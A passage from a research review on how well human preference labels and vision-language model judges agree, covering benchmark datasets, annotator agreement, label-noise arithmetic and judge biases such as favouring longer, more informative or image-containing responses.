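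In 57.4% of MMRB2's pairs, both responses come from the same model, so a judge can't choose by recognising which model is usually better and has to find a difference between two outputs of similar quality.

### Votes from the public

Public arenas collect preferences without hiring annotators. On Lu and colleagues' WildVision, users can chat about their image over several turns before they vote, and they can add a reason for their choice. Only users vote, but GPT-4V sorts the conversations by task and subject. Any result for a single category, such as which model people prefer for a certain kind of task, therefore depends partly on that sorting.

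A much larger collection comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which added images in June 2024. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reports 17,429 votes collected in about two weeks, on conversations in more than 60 languages. By 13 March 2026, the vision leaderboard of Arena (2026) used 694,202 votes on 102 models. The site is still adding vision models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a new one from Nvidia in October.

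*VisionArena*, a collection of 230,000 conversations with preference labels, comes from the same site. When a user uploads an image in the first turn, the site picks two VLMs at random to answer (*VisionArena*, 2025). A conversation in that version of the interface can include only one image, so the votes don't cover tasks such as comparing two photos.

LMArena says that anyone can vote. Voters choose to visit the site and bring their own questions, so they are not a random sample of any population and are probably more interested in AI than most people. Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favouring a brand, but not from favouring a longer or friendlier answer.

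Voters often can't tell which answer is true, even if they want to check. Someone who uploads a photo of a mushroom and asks what it is probably doesn't know, and may vote for the answer that sounds more certain. An expert annotator could have good reason to choose the other answer.

Arena uses its votes to rank models, and random mistakes matter little for this purpose. If 20% of votes go to the worse response, thousands of votes will still usually put the better model ahead. But if researchers use the same votes to test a judge, each vote becomes the label of one pair, and a perfect judge scores only 80%. Each conversation also has only one voter, so researchers can't identify doubtful votes by comparing voters. Arena votes therefore need further checking before they can serve as test labels, and Li and colleagues checked the WildVision pairs in VL-RewardBench.

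### Rankings and written criteria

Another way to get more labels from the same annotators is to have them rank several responses. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents 120,000 human-labelled comparison pairs for training models. The project also produced a small test set, MM-RLHF-RewardBench. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a fixed set of models wrote several responses to each prompt, and people ranked them by hand. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, so ranking saves a lot of work. However, the six labels aren't independent, and if an annotator puts the best response last by mistake, three of them are wrong.

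The fixed set of models creates another problem. Stronger models write more of the chosen responses, so a reward model can learn to recognise their style instead of judging the content, even if all the labels are right. *DT2IT-MRM* usually takes all responses to a prompt from one model to avoid this in its own training data, much as Yasunaga and colleagues did for their knowledge and mathematics questions.

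MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 samples. For a judge with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, so small differences between judges mean little. The benchmark's stricter measure, Acc+, counts a prompt as correct only if the judge gets every pair for that prompt right. If a prompt has three pairs and errors are independent, a judge that gets each pair right 80% of the time gets all three right only 51% of the time.

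Researchers who reuse a dataset sometimes change its human labels. To train a reward model, *DT2IT-MRM* combined MM-RLHF with four other preference datasets and had several existing reward models vote on each label. It reversed the half of the contradicted labels that the vote opposed most strongly. It then checked the pairs with its own reward model and had several VLMs vote on those where that model disagreed with the label. The final training set can therefore contain MM-RLHF pairs in which model judgments have replaced the human ranking.

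Two datasets are called Omni-RewardBench. One comes from *Omni-Reward*, which appeared in October 2025 and later at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The other appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. A score on "Omni-RewardBench" is ambiguous unless the dataset's source is given.

The October 2025 dataset has 3,725 pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, including 528 pairs of text responses to questions about images. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the label records which response is better by that criterion alone. In one example, two models have written a poem about a photo of two cats, and the criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes the cats and their positions. The preferred poem might be different under another criterion, such as humour. Specifying the criterion makes a preference label easier to check because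 annotators don't have to guess which quality matters most.

For *Omni-Reward*, three of the paper's authors, all doctoral students in computer science, wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They could choose either response or call a tie. The paper reports that the team removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed about the preference.

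The instructions require annotators to read both responses before writing a criterion, so they are likely to pick differences they have already noticed. This makes agreement easier to reach than if the criteria were written in advance. The labels also come from a team of only three computer scientists. They can judge which poem describes the cats more fully, but their agreement is weaker evidence of what a wider public would find beautiful or funny.

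In the table below, a label counts as human if people's judgements alone determine which response is chosen and which is rejected. "Human check and known answer" means that people approved the reasoning in the chosen response and the rejected response has a wrong final answer.

| Dataset | Size | Human | Human check and known answer | Answer-derived only | Model | What models did instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
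| Multimodal RewardBench, full | 5,211 pairs | 24.5% | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0% | Wrote the long responses and the faulty LaTeX code |
| Multimodal RewardBench, public | 4,711 pairs | 27.1% | 24.3% | 48.6% | 0% | The same |
| MMRB2 | 4,000 pairs | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0% | 0% | Produced the responses, wrote some prompts and removed easy pairs in three of four tasks |
| WildVision and Arena | 694,202 votes on Arena's vision leaderboard by March 2026 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Wrote the responses; GPT-4V sorted WildVision's conversations |
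| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 samples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Wrote the responses |
| Omni-RewardBench (October 2025) | 3,725 pairs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Produced the responses |

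## How often do people agree with each other, and models with people?

People who label preference pairs agree with each other on about half to nearly all of the pairs, depending on the study. Much of that spread comes from how researchers measured agreement and which pairs they used, so a higher figure doesn't always mean better labels.

### Agreement among people

For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues compared annotators on 100 samples. Cohen's kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. If the annotators used two options about equally often, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to agreement on 85% of the samples, and the range corresponds to 78% to 95%. With only 100 samples, two annotators whose true agreement rate is 85% could easily agree on anywhere from 78% to 92% of them, so chance may explain much of the range. The annotators had also refined their guidelines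 together in group discussions, which probably increased their agreement.

Yasunaga and colleagues report 75% agreement on correctness for Multimodal RewardBench, counting only cases where all three annotators agreed. If three annotators answer yes or no and are not unanimous, they split two to one, so one of the three possible pairs still agrees. The average agreement between two annotators is therefore higher, at 0.75 + 0.25/3, or about 83%.

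The revised instructions raised the rate of "non-disagreement" about which response is better from 63% to 75%. This measure must be stricter than requiring at least two of three people to give the same answer, because people choosing at random among the three options would meet that standard 78% of the time.

Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement for MMRB2, excluding ties and disputed pairs. Agreement varies little between the three tasks where people compared outputs (95.2% to 96.3%). Removing disputed pairs raises agreement even if no annotator becomes more careful. Suppose three annotators each independently pick the better response 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, and all three agree on 52%. Keeping only the unanimous pairs raises agreement from 68% to 100%.

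MMRB2's rules are milder, since a pair can stay with one dissenter, but they also raise measured agreement. Filtering does improve the labels. In the example, the majority is right on 90% of all pairs and on 98% of the unanimous ones. The 95.6% agreement rate describes the pairs in the dataset fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how often people would agree on new ones.

The number of options also affects how often people would agree by chance. Lu and colleagues compared the votes of WildVision's users with the choices of two experts on 100 samples and found 72.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.59. With two evenly used options, 72.5% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.45. The higher kappa implies a chance agreement of about 33%, which fits a choice among more than two options. Users had four, including a tie and "both bad", and two people voting at random in the same proportions as the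 users would agree about 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Reported agreement | What the raters agreed on | Approximate agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Mean kappa of 0.70 | Verdicts on 100 samples | 85%, if they used two options equally |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75% unanimous | Whether one response is correct, judged by three people | 83% |
| MMRB2 | 95.6% | Which response is better, without ties or disputed pairs | 95.6% |
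| WildVision | 72.5%, kappa of 0.59 | Votes of users and experts on 100 samples | 72.5%, probably with more than two options |

The last column isn't a ranking of the datasets by label quality, even though its figures are on a common scale. Judging whether one response contains a major error is a different task from choosing between two responses, and only the MMRB2 figure excludes disputed pairs.

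### What wrong labels do to a score

A short formula gives the effect of wrong labels on a judge's score. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the response that is really better, and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The verdict matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors, then:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

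For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time, tested on labels of which 10% are wrong, scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. The same formula can show how far each score is from guessing:

observed accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5)

When 10% of labels are wrong, each judge's measured accuracy exceeds chance by only 80% as much as it would with correct labels. The judges' ranking stays the same, but a five-point gap between two of them shrinks to four points, and researchers need over 50% more pairs to detect it.

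The formula can also be used to calculate a judge's true accuracy from its measured score. A judge that scores 72% on labels with 10% errors is right on (0.72 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 77.5% of pairs. A perfect judge would score 72% only if 28% of the labels were wrong.

Researchers rarely know *e*, but they can estimate it roughly from how often people agree. If two people err independently, each at a rate *r*, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2r(1 − r) of cases. Agreement of 83% then implies that each person is wrong about 9% of the time, and that a majority of three is wrong about 2% of the time. This estimate is too low if the same blurry detail misleads all three people. The formula for observed accuracy also fails if a judge shares the labeller's mistakes.

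For labels that record only a preference, *e* can only mean the share of pairs where the label differs from what most people in some group would choose.

### GPT-4V and human choices

Early comparisons between a model's labels and people's choices looked encouraging. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the first paper on the VLFeedback data, had three people compare responses using the same guide as GPT-4V. On average, GPT-4V's preference matched theirs on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. The 2024 VLFeedback paper (Li, Xie and colleagues) repeated the test with 200 comparisons, and GPT-4V matched people 76% of the time, as often as people matched each other. On another 200 comparisons, with prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V matched people 71% of the time and people matched each other 69%.

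The drop from 83.1% to 76% may be chance, since the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points for 100 comparisons and ±6 for 200. The same margins apply to the claim that GPT-4V agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. If the claim holds, GPT-4V's choice predicts one person's choice about as well as another person's choice would. However, GPT-4V may disagree with people for different reasons than people disagree with each other. In some of the disagreements that Li, Xie and colleagues show, GPT-4V misread the image or gave contradictory reasons.

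Many of these comparisons were probably easy because the responses came from 12 models that varied widely in quality. On a five-point scale, GPT-4V rated its own responses 4.70 on average and the weakest model's 2.35.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They had six VLMs respond to images and instructions from 14 datasets, covering topics including captions, charts, mathematics and AI-generated pictures. Six of the authors labelled the responses, and the team compared their labels with the verdicts of several VLMs.

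| Judge | Match with people, ties included | Match with people, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 46.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 43.8% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.4% | 50.4% |

Agreement varied widely around the averages. With ties left out, GPT-4V matched people on 92.2% of pairs about AI-generated images but only 64.7% of pairs from a set of science questions. The models also agreed with people most when choosing between two responses. When GPT-4V instead scored single responses from 1 to 5, the correlation with human scores was only 0.49.

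Ties account for much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM tended strongly to name a winner, possibly because their training data contained few ties. GPT-4V called ties about as often as people did, but including ties still lowered its agreement with people by 14 points. It must often have called ties on pairs that people did not consider equal.

The WildVision votes show the same difficulty in a more natural setting. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the conversations and the same four options that users had, and it matched the user's vote 57% of the time. Merging "tie" and "both bad" into one option raised the match only to 58%, so confusion between those two options was a minor problem. On left and right votes alone, GPT-4V matched users 78% of the time. It was much better at picking a winner than at recognising cases of "tie" or "both bad", which made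 up 29% of the votes on the site.

### Why models can agree with each other more than with people

Several models may agree because they are right or because they share a bias. For example, three model judges that always pick the longer response agree on every pair, whatever the responses contain.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the cultural values that generated images convey, such as whether a classroom scene suggests hierarchy or equality. In one experiment, three people and three VLMs compared 60 pairs of images, with the two images in each pair generated by different systems from the same prompt. They said which image expressed a given value more strongly, or that the two were about the same. The models judged each pair in both orders, and a model's answer counted only if it was the same both times.

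| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| One model with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| Best single model with the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Majority of models with the human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The human majority called the images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, and the model majority did so in 5. When the human majority chose an image, the model majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

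The 38% agreement between the human and model majorities represents 23 of the 60 pairs. Both majorities chose the same image in 22 of those, so they agreed on a tie only once. In the other 29 pairs that people considered equal, the models either chose a winner or failed to reach a majority. The two majorities chose opposite images in at most four pairs. The models therefore usually chose the same image as people when people had a preference, but they had a much lower threshold for preferring one image over the other.

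A vote among models doesn't correct a threshold that they all share. Here the three models were combined, and their majority vote agreed with people less than the best single model did. With only 60 pairs and three annotators, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 30 ties and 5 is too large to be due to chance.

In the same study, agreement depended on the question. When Lyu and colleagues asked whether an image expressed a value at all, instead of which image expressed it more strongly, the models' majority verdict matched the human one 84.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. Part of that match may come from the procedure, because the annotators reviewed pieces of evidence that models had proposed, and people who start from a model's suggestions tend to move towards them. The annotators accepted about 85% of these pieces, including most of those that the models'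 own majority vote had rejected.

### Judge scores on datasets without ties

Because Multimodal RewardBench and MMRB2 leave out ties, a judge that can't recognise one loses nothing on these datasets.

The scores are still modest. On Multimodal RewardBench, which Yasunaga and colleagues published in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared the top score of 72.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 71.5%. Llama 3.2 90B scored 62.4%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 48.9%, no better than guessing.

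Easy pairs raise the overall figures. The top three judges scored 86% to 87% on the 1,200 short questions with known answers, but their results work out to 65% to 66% on the 1,277 pairs that people compared. Annotators agreed with each other about 83% of the time on whether a response was correct, so human disagreement probably explains only part of the shortfall.

On pairs that people compared, the top judges did worse when one response was correct and the other was not (63% to 64%) than when the label recorded only a preference (68% to 69%). This is surprising because a factual error gives the judge something definite to find. The judges may assess style and completeness more reliably than they check claims against the picture, which would explain the result.

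Hu and colleagues tested newer judges on MMRB2, where the pairs are harder and most of the responses contain generated images.

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
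| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average of the 15 prompted judges in the January 2026 version of the paper, and Qwen3-VL-32B led the freely available models. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower than it did on Multimodal RewardBench, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. It did barely better than guessing on reasoning, which is a concern because many benchmarks have used it as their judge.

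Reward models trained on human preferences did not close the gap. On single-image editing, EditReward scored 67.2%, compared with 66.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The general-purpose VLM that EditReward was built from scored 57.8%. On image generation, the older ImageReward scored 54.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these reward models were trained on images from older generators and transfer poorly to newer ones.

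Hu and colleagues compare the judges' results with a figure of more than 90% for people. The comparison makes the judges look worse than they are, because removing disputed pairs raises the human figure, and filtering out easy pairs in the three generation tasks probably lowers the judges' scores. The gap would probably be smaller on an unselected sample, but it is unlikely to disappear.

Model judges also usually repeat their errors when they judge the same pair again, so collecting more verdicts helps little. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on each pair, accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 72.5%. If each verdict had independently had a 71.3% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 92% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved about as little, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve.

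### Pairs from one model and pairs from two

On MMRB2's three generation tasks, model judges agree with people more often when the two responses come from different models. For image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro: same model / different models | GPT-5: same model / different models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: same model / different models |
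|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 70.4% / 79.7% | 66.8% / 75.6% | 68.4% / 73.4% |
| Image editing | 71.0% / 79.3% | 71.7% / 76.2% | 66.7% / 76.6% |
| Mixed text and images | 72.8% / 82.0% | 69.4% / 82.1% | 70.7% / 81.9% |
| Reasoning | 78.7% / 79.8% | 68.4% / 70.8% | 70.5% / 65.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to larger differences in quality between the outputs of two models. A judge could also score higher by recognising the stronger model's style. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. Finding that people also agree with each other much less on pairs from the same model would support the first explanation.

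For reasoning, the gap is small or reversed, probably because one response in each pair is flawed, even when the same model wrote both.

A single accuracy figure therefore depends on the mix of pairs. With the same judge and task, the image generation score could have been anywhere between 70% and 80%. The lower figure matters more to anyone who wants a judge to choose the best of several outputs from one model.

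### Single pairs and whole rankings

A judge can rank models well even if it often gets single pairs wrong. Lu and colleagues had each model answer 500 prompts from WildVision users, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from user votes, where 1 means an identical order. But when they checked a different judge, GPT-4V, against single votes, it matched only 78% of them, even with ties excluded.

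Averaging over many prompts explains the difference. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, with errors that don't depend on which model wrote the answer. The judge then prefers A on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of prompts. A comes out ahead about 99% of the time over 500 prompts, but only about three times in four over 50 prompts.

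More prompts don't help if the judge's errors favour one model, as probably happened in WildVision. User votes put Gemini Pro Vision slightly above Claude 3 Sonnet, and the ratings imply that it should win about 52% of their direct comparisons. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave it 163 wins and 310 losses. One possible cause is a preference for longer answers, since Gemini Pro Vision's were about half as long on average. The overall correlation stayed high, partly because the ranked models differed widely in strength. GPT-4o scored 89 out of 100 and the weakest model scored 6, so almost any sensible judge would rank those two correctly.

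A ranking of a few outputs for one prompt doesn't benefit from averaging in this way. In *AVENUE*, Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026) tested judges of systems that edit the sound and picture of video clips. Thirteen people ranked the systems' outputs for 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs of outputs. The team measured how often each judge matched a single person, how often it matched the majority of 12 people, and how closely its ranking for each edit followed the combined human ranking. For the last measure they used Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

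| Rater | Kendall's tau-b | Match with the majority of 12 | Match with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.546 | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.440 | 73.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.359 | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.353 | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 0.117 | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.092 | 64.8% | 60.4% |

Qwen3-Omni's agreement is about four points below people's when measured against one person, and nearly seven points below when measured against the majority. One person's choice is noisy, which narrows the measured gap between good and mediocre raters, just as wrong labels do. Kendall's tau-b shows an even wider gap, 0.353 against 0.546. Without ties, these values would mean that two rankings put about 68% and 77% of pairs in the same order, respectively.

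These results also test the assumption that errors are independent. If the majority of 12 is right, the formula predicts that Qwen3-Omni will match a single person 63% of the time and that two people will match each other 67% of the time. Both actual figures are about four points higher, as one would expect if people and models tend to depart from the majority on the same difficult pairs.

The figures leave out pairs on which a judge gave tied scores and then did not pick the same winner in both orders. Kim and colleagues calculate the human figures on the same pairs, so the comparison is fair, but a judge could agree with people less often across all 260 pairs.

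## What systematic errors do vision-language judges make?

Of two judges with the same accuracy, one might err at random and the other whenever the worse answer is longer. More data averages out only the random errors. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers. A judge that picks the longer answer because of its length on 40% of pairs, and splits the rest evenly, prefers that model on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of prompts. Going from 500 prompts to 5,000 shrinks the margin of error from about four points to about one, but the result stays near 70%.

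Asking the same judge again doesn't remove a systematic error either, which is probably why nine verdicts per pair barely helped the judges on MMRB2. Voting corrects only errors that change from one run to the next. If a judge picks the right response to a pair 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time, but if it does so 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. With enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of pairs on which the judge usually picks the right response. Hu and colleagues' nine-vote result for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore suggests that the model usually picks the wrong response on more than a quarter of the pairs.

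### Favouring the answer that says more

Zou and colleagues describe an informativeness bias, a judge's tendency to favour the more informative answer even when it conflicts with the image. An informative answer adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. To find the more informative answer in each pair, the team gave GPT-4o the question and both answers without the image. On 100 samples from each of two benchmarks, people made the same choice as GPT-4o in 91% and 94% of cases.

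The team then split the pairs by whether the chosen answer was the more informative one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the chosen answer says more − accuracy when it says less

A perfect judge has a bias of 0, and a judge that always picks the more informative answer has a bias of 100 points. The table gives results on Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge dataset. Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH as a remedy.

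| Judge | Accuracy when the chosen answer says more | Accuracy when it says less | Bias | Bias with BIRCH | Overall accuracy, before and after BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.8 | 66.5% → 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 35.9 | 65.3% → 75.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 36.7 | 65.4% → 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 31.4 | 66.9% → 73.4% |
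| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 27.5 | 59.2% → 63.1% |

Every judge in the table does worse than guessing when the chosen answer is the less informative one. GPT-4o's results are what we would expect if it simply picked the more informative answer on 59% of pairs and judged 64% of the others correctly.

This does not show in the overall scores because the chosen answer is the more informative one in 68% of the pairs. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68%, slightly better than any of the eight judges the team tested without BIRCH. When the team balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

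Judges often answer a question correctly when asked it directly, even when they misjudge responses to it, so misperceiving the image doesn't explain most of these errors. The errors may come partly from the judging instructions. A common prompt lists accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a judge can assess the last four from the text alone.

BIRCH makes the judge check the answers before comparing them:

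1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text, called an anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and two benchmarks. A simpler method, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. This method helped with uninformative correct answers, but it also made the judge reject true details that its own answer left out. BIRCH's anchor avoids this problem because it starts from the details in both candidates.

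BIRCH roughly doubles the judging time, and it only works if the judge can spot the errors. In one failure, the judge copied an incorrect figure of 5.2 million into the anchor instead of the correct 5,200 million. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o is right on only 45.3% of the pairs in which the chosen answer contains less information.

### Length, and what matching it achieves

Informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for detail can look like a preference for length. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way as informativeness bias, as the difference in accuracy between pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge data, the difference was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below each model's informativeness bias.

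To separate the effect of informativeness from that of length, the team had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length matching therefore leaves most of the bias in place. The measured drop may be inaccurate, because padding can also make an answer clumsy and so less attractive to the judge.

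*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured length bias as how often judges prefer a longer but incorrect answer. The rates for 15 open models ranged from 34% to 43% on VL-RewardBench pairs. Without a matching rate for shorter but incorrect answers, these figures don't show that the judges favour length.

Reward models can also learn patterns in the text of their training data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models with and without images on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, three of the sources of VL-RewardBench. On held-out pairs from the dataset each was trained on, the text-only models scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%, almost as high as the models with images (87.1%, 100% and 87.0%). Balancing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses lowered the text-only scores only slightly.

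The near-perfect score on POVID shows that a reward model can also learn to penalise descriptions that the question didn't ask for, without checking whether they are true. The errors that GPT-4V inserted into the rejected responses often include such descriptions. These habits transfer badly to other datasets. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two. Giving more weight to training pairs on which a text-only model fails raised the average on the other two to 78.5%.

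### Judging without the image

Removing the image directly tests whether a judge uses it. Zou and colleagues found that when the image was removed, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge data, and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. None of the six judges tested lost more than about four points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored a point higher on the MLLM-as-a-Judge data without the image.

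If a judge's accuracy barely changes when it is given the image, the image added little useful information, but many verdicts may still have changed. For example, if the image corrects 10% of verdicts and spoils 9%, accuracy rises by only one point although 19% of verdicts are different. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports a similar effect for judges that label sentences as figurative or literal. Attaching a matching image changed 15.9% of the labels, and attaching a misleading one changed 14.7%. Agreement with the human majority stayed between 53.7% and 54.7%, with or without an image. Researchers who test judges on response pairs should therefore report the share of changed verdicts as well as the change in accuracy.

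In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) measured changes in scores instead of verdicts. They had 26 judges rate single responses from 1 to 10, first with the real image and then with a black or unrelated one. They divided each drop in score by the largest possible drop, so 100% means the score fell to 1.

| Judge | Average fall with a black image | Average fall with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
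| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8% | 21% |

If its score fell at GPT-5.1's average rate, a response scored 9 would still get about 7.5 when the image is black. A judge might treat a black image as a technical fault and score the response leniently, but that can't explain the small falls with unrelated images. Judges differ widely, so the claim that they ignore the image is too broad. Gemini 3 Pro clearly detects when the image is missing or wrong, although this is easier than finding one false detail in a long description.

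### Plausible explanations

A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it comes with a plausible explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by changing the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Fourteen judges assessed 96 wrong and 84 correct answers about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations.

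The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plain justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when the added text was generic, so extra text alone doesn't account for the effect.

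The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting slightly more wrong answers when explanations were present. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

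These judges assessed one answer at a time. In a preference pair, equal leniency toward both responses wouldn't change the winner. The risk of choosing the wrong winner is greatest when only one response has an explanation, or when one explanation is much more convincing than the other.

### Responses that contain images

Some pairs in MMRB2's reasoning task compare a response containing images with a text-only response. Every judge that Hu and colleagues tested favoured the response with images on these pairs. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the chosen response had images and 38.9% of the time when it was text-only. The same gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 was right on no more than 14% of the pairs where the chosen response was text-only.

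Gemini 3 Pro did much better but still showed the bias. Its gap was 17.9 points when the rejected response had faulty reasoning and 15.0 points when it had a wrong answer.

GPT-5's results are consistent with a judge that picks the response with images regardless of quality on about half of these pairs and is right on 77% of the rest. That 77% is close to GPT-5's accuracy of 76% to 80% on pairs in which both responses contain only text. GPT-5 seems able to assess the reasoning, but the presence of images often outweighs that assessment. The cause is unclear, but GPT-5 may treat images as signs of extra effort or evidence, which would make this another form of informativeness bias.

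GPT-5 would score about 64% accuracy on an equal mix of the two kinds of pair, which looks like generally weak performance. Only splitting the results by format reveals the bias, and showing the responses in both orders does not remove it.

### Order, and what swapping achieves

Position bias varies widely between judges. Laskar and colleagues translated VL-RewardBench into 24 languages, had judges compare every pair in both orders, and measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Averaged over all 25 languages, the bias was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 36.4 for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B and 55.9 for InternVL3.5-2B. For the InternVL and Gemma families, it was about twice as large in other languages as in English.

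On a second set of pairs, about charts, no open judge had a bias above 6.2 points. This may be partly because of how bias is measured. If the chosen response comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders, so its measured bias is zero.

Counting the verdicts that change when the candidates swap order is more reliable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts from four text-only judges that had to name a winner. One possible cause is that attention, the process by which a language model weighs the parts of its input, favours earlier text.

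Failing to vary the order of the responses can invalidate a result. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the original test of the reward model R1-Reward always showed the chosen response first. In a new test on VL-RewardBench, the model scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The original code also had trouble extracting verdicts from repetitive outputs.

Swapping the order works well against a constant preference for one position, especially if researchers keep the strength of each verdict. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this for generated images by adding up the judge's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours one image, over both orders. Suppose a judge favours image A over image B by 0.5 on its merits and favours whichever image comes first by 2. It then favours A by 2.5 when A comes first and B by 1.5 when B comes first. Counting votes gives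 a tie, but adding the log-odds gives 1.0 for A because the position effects cancel.

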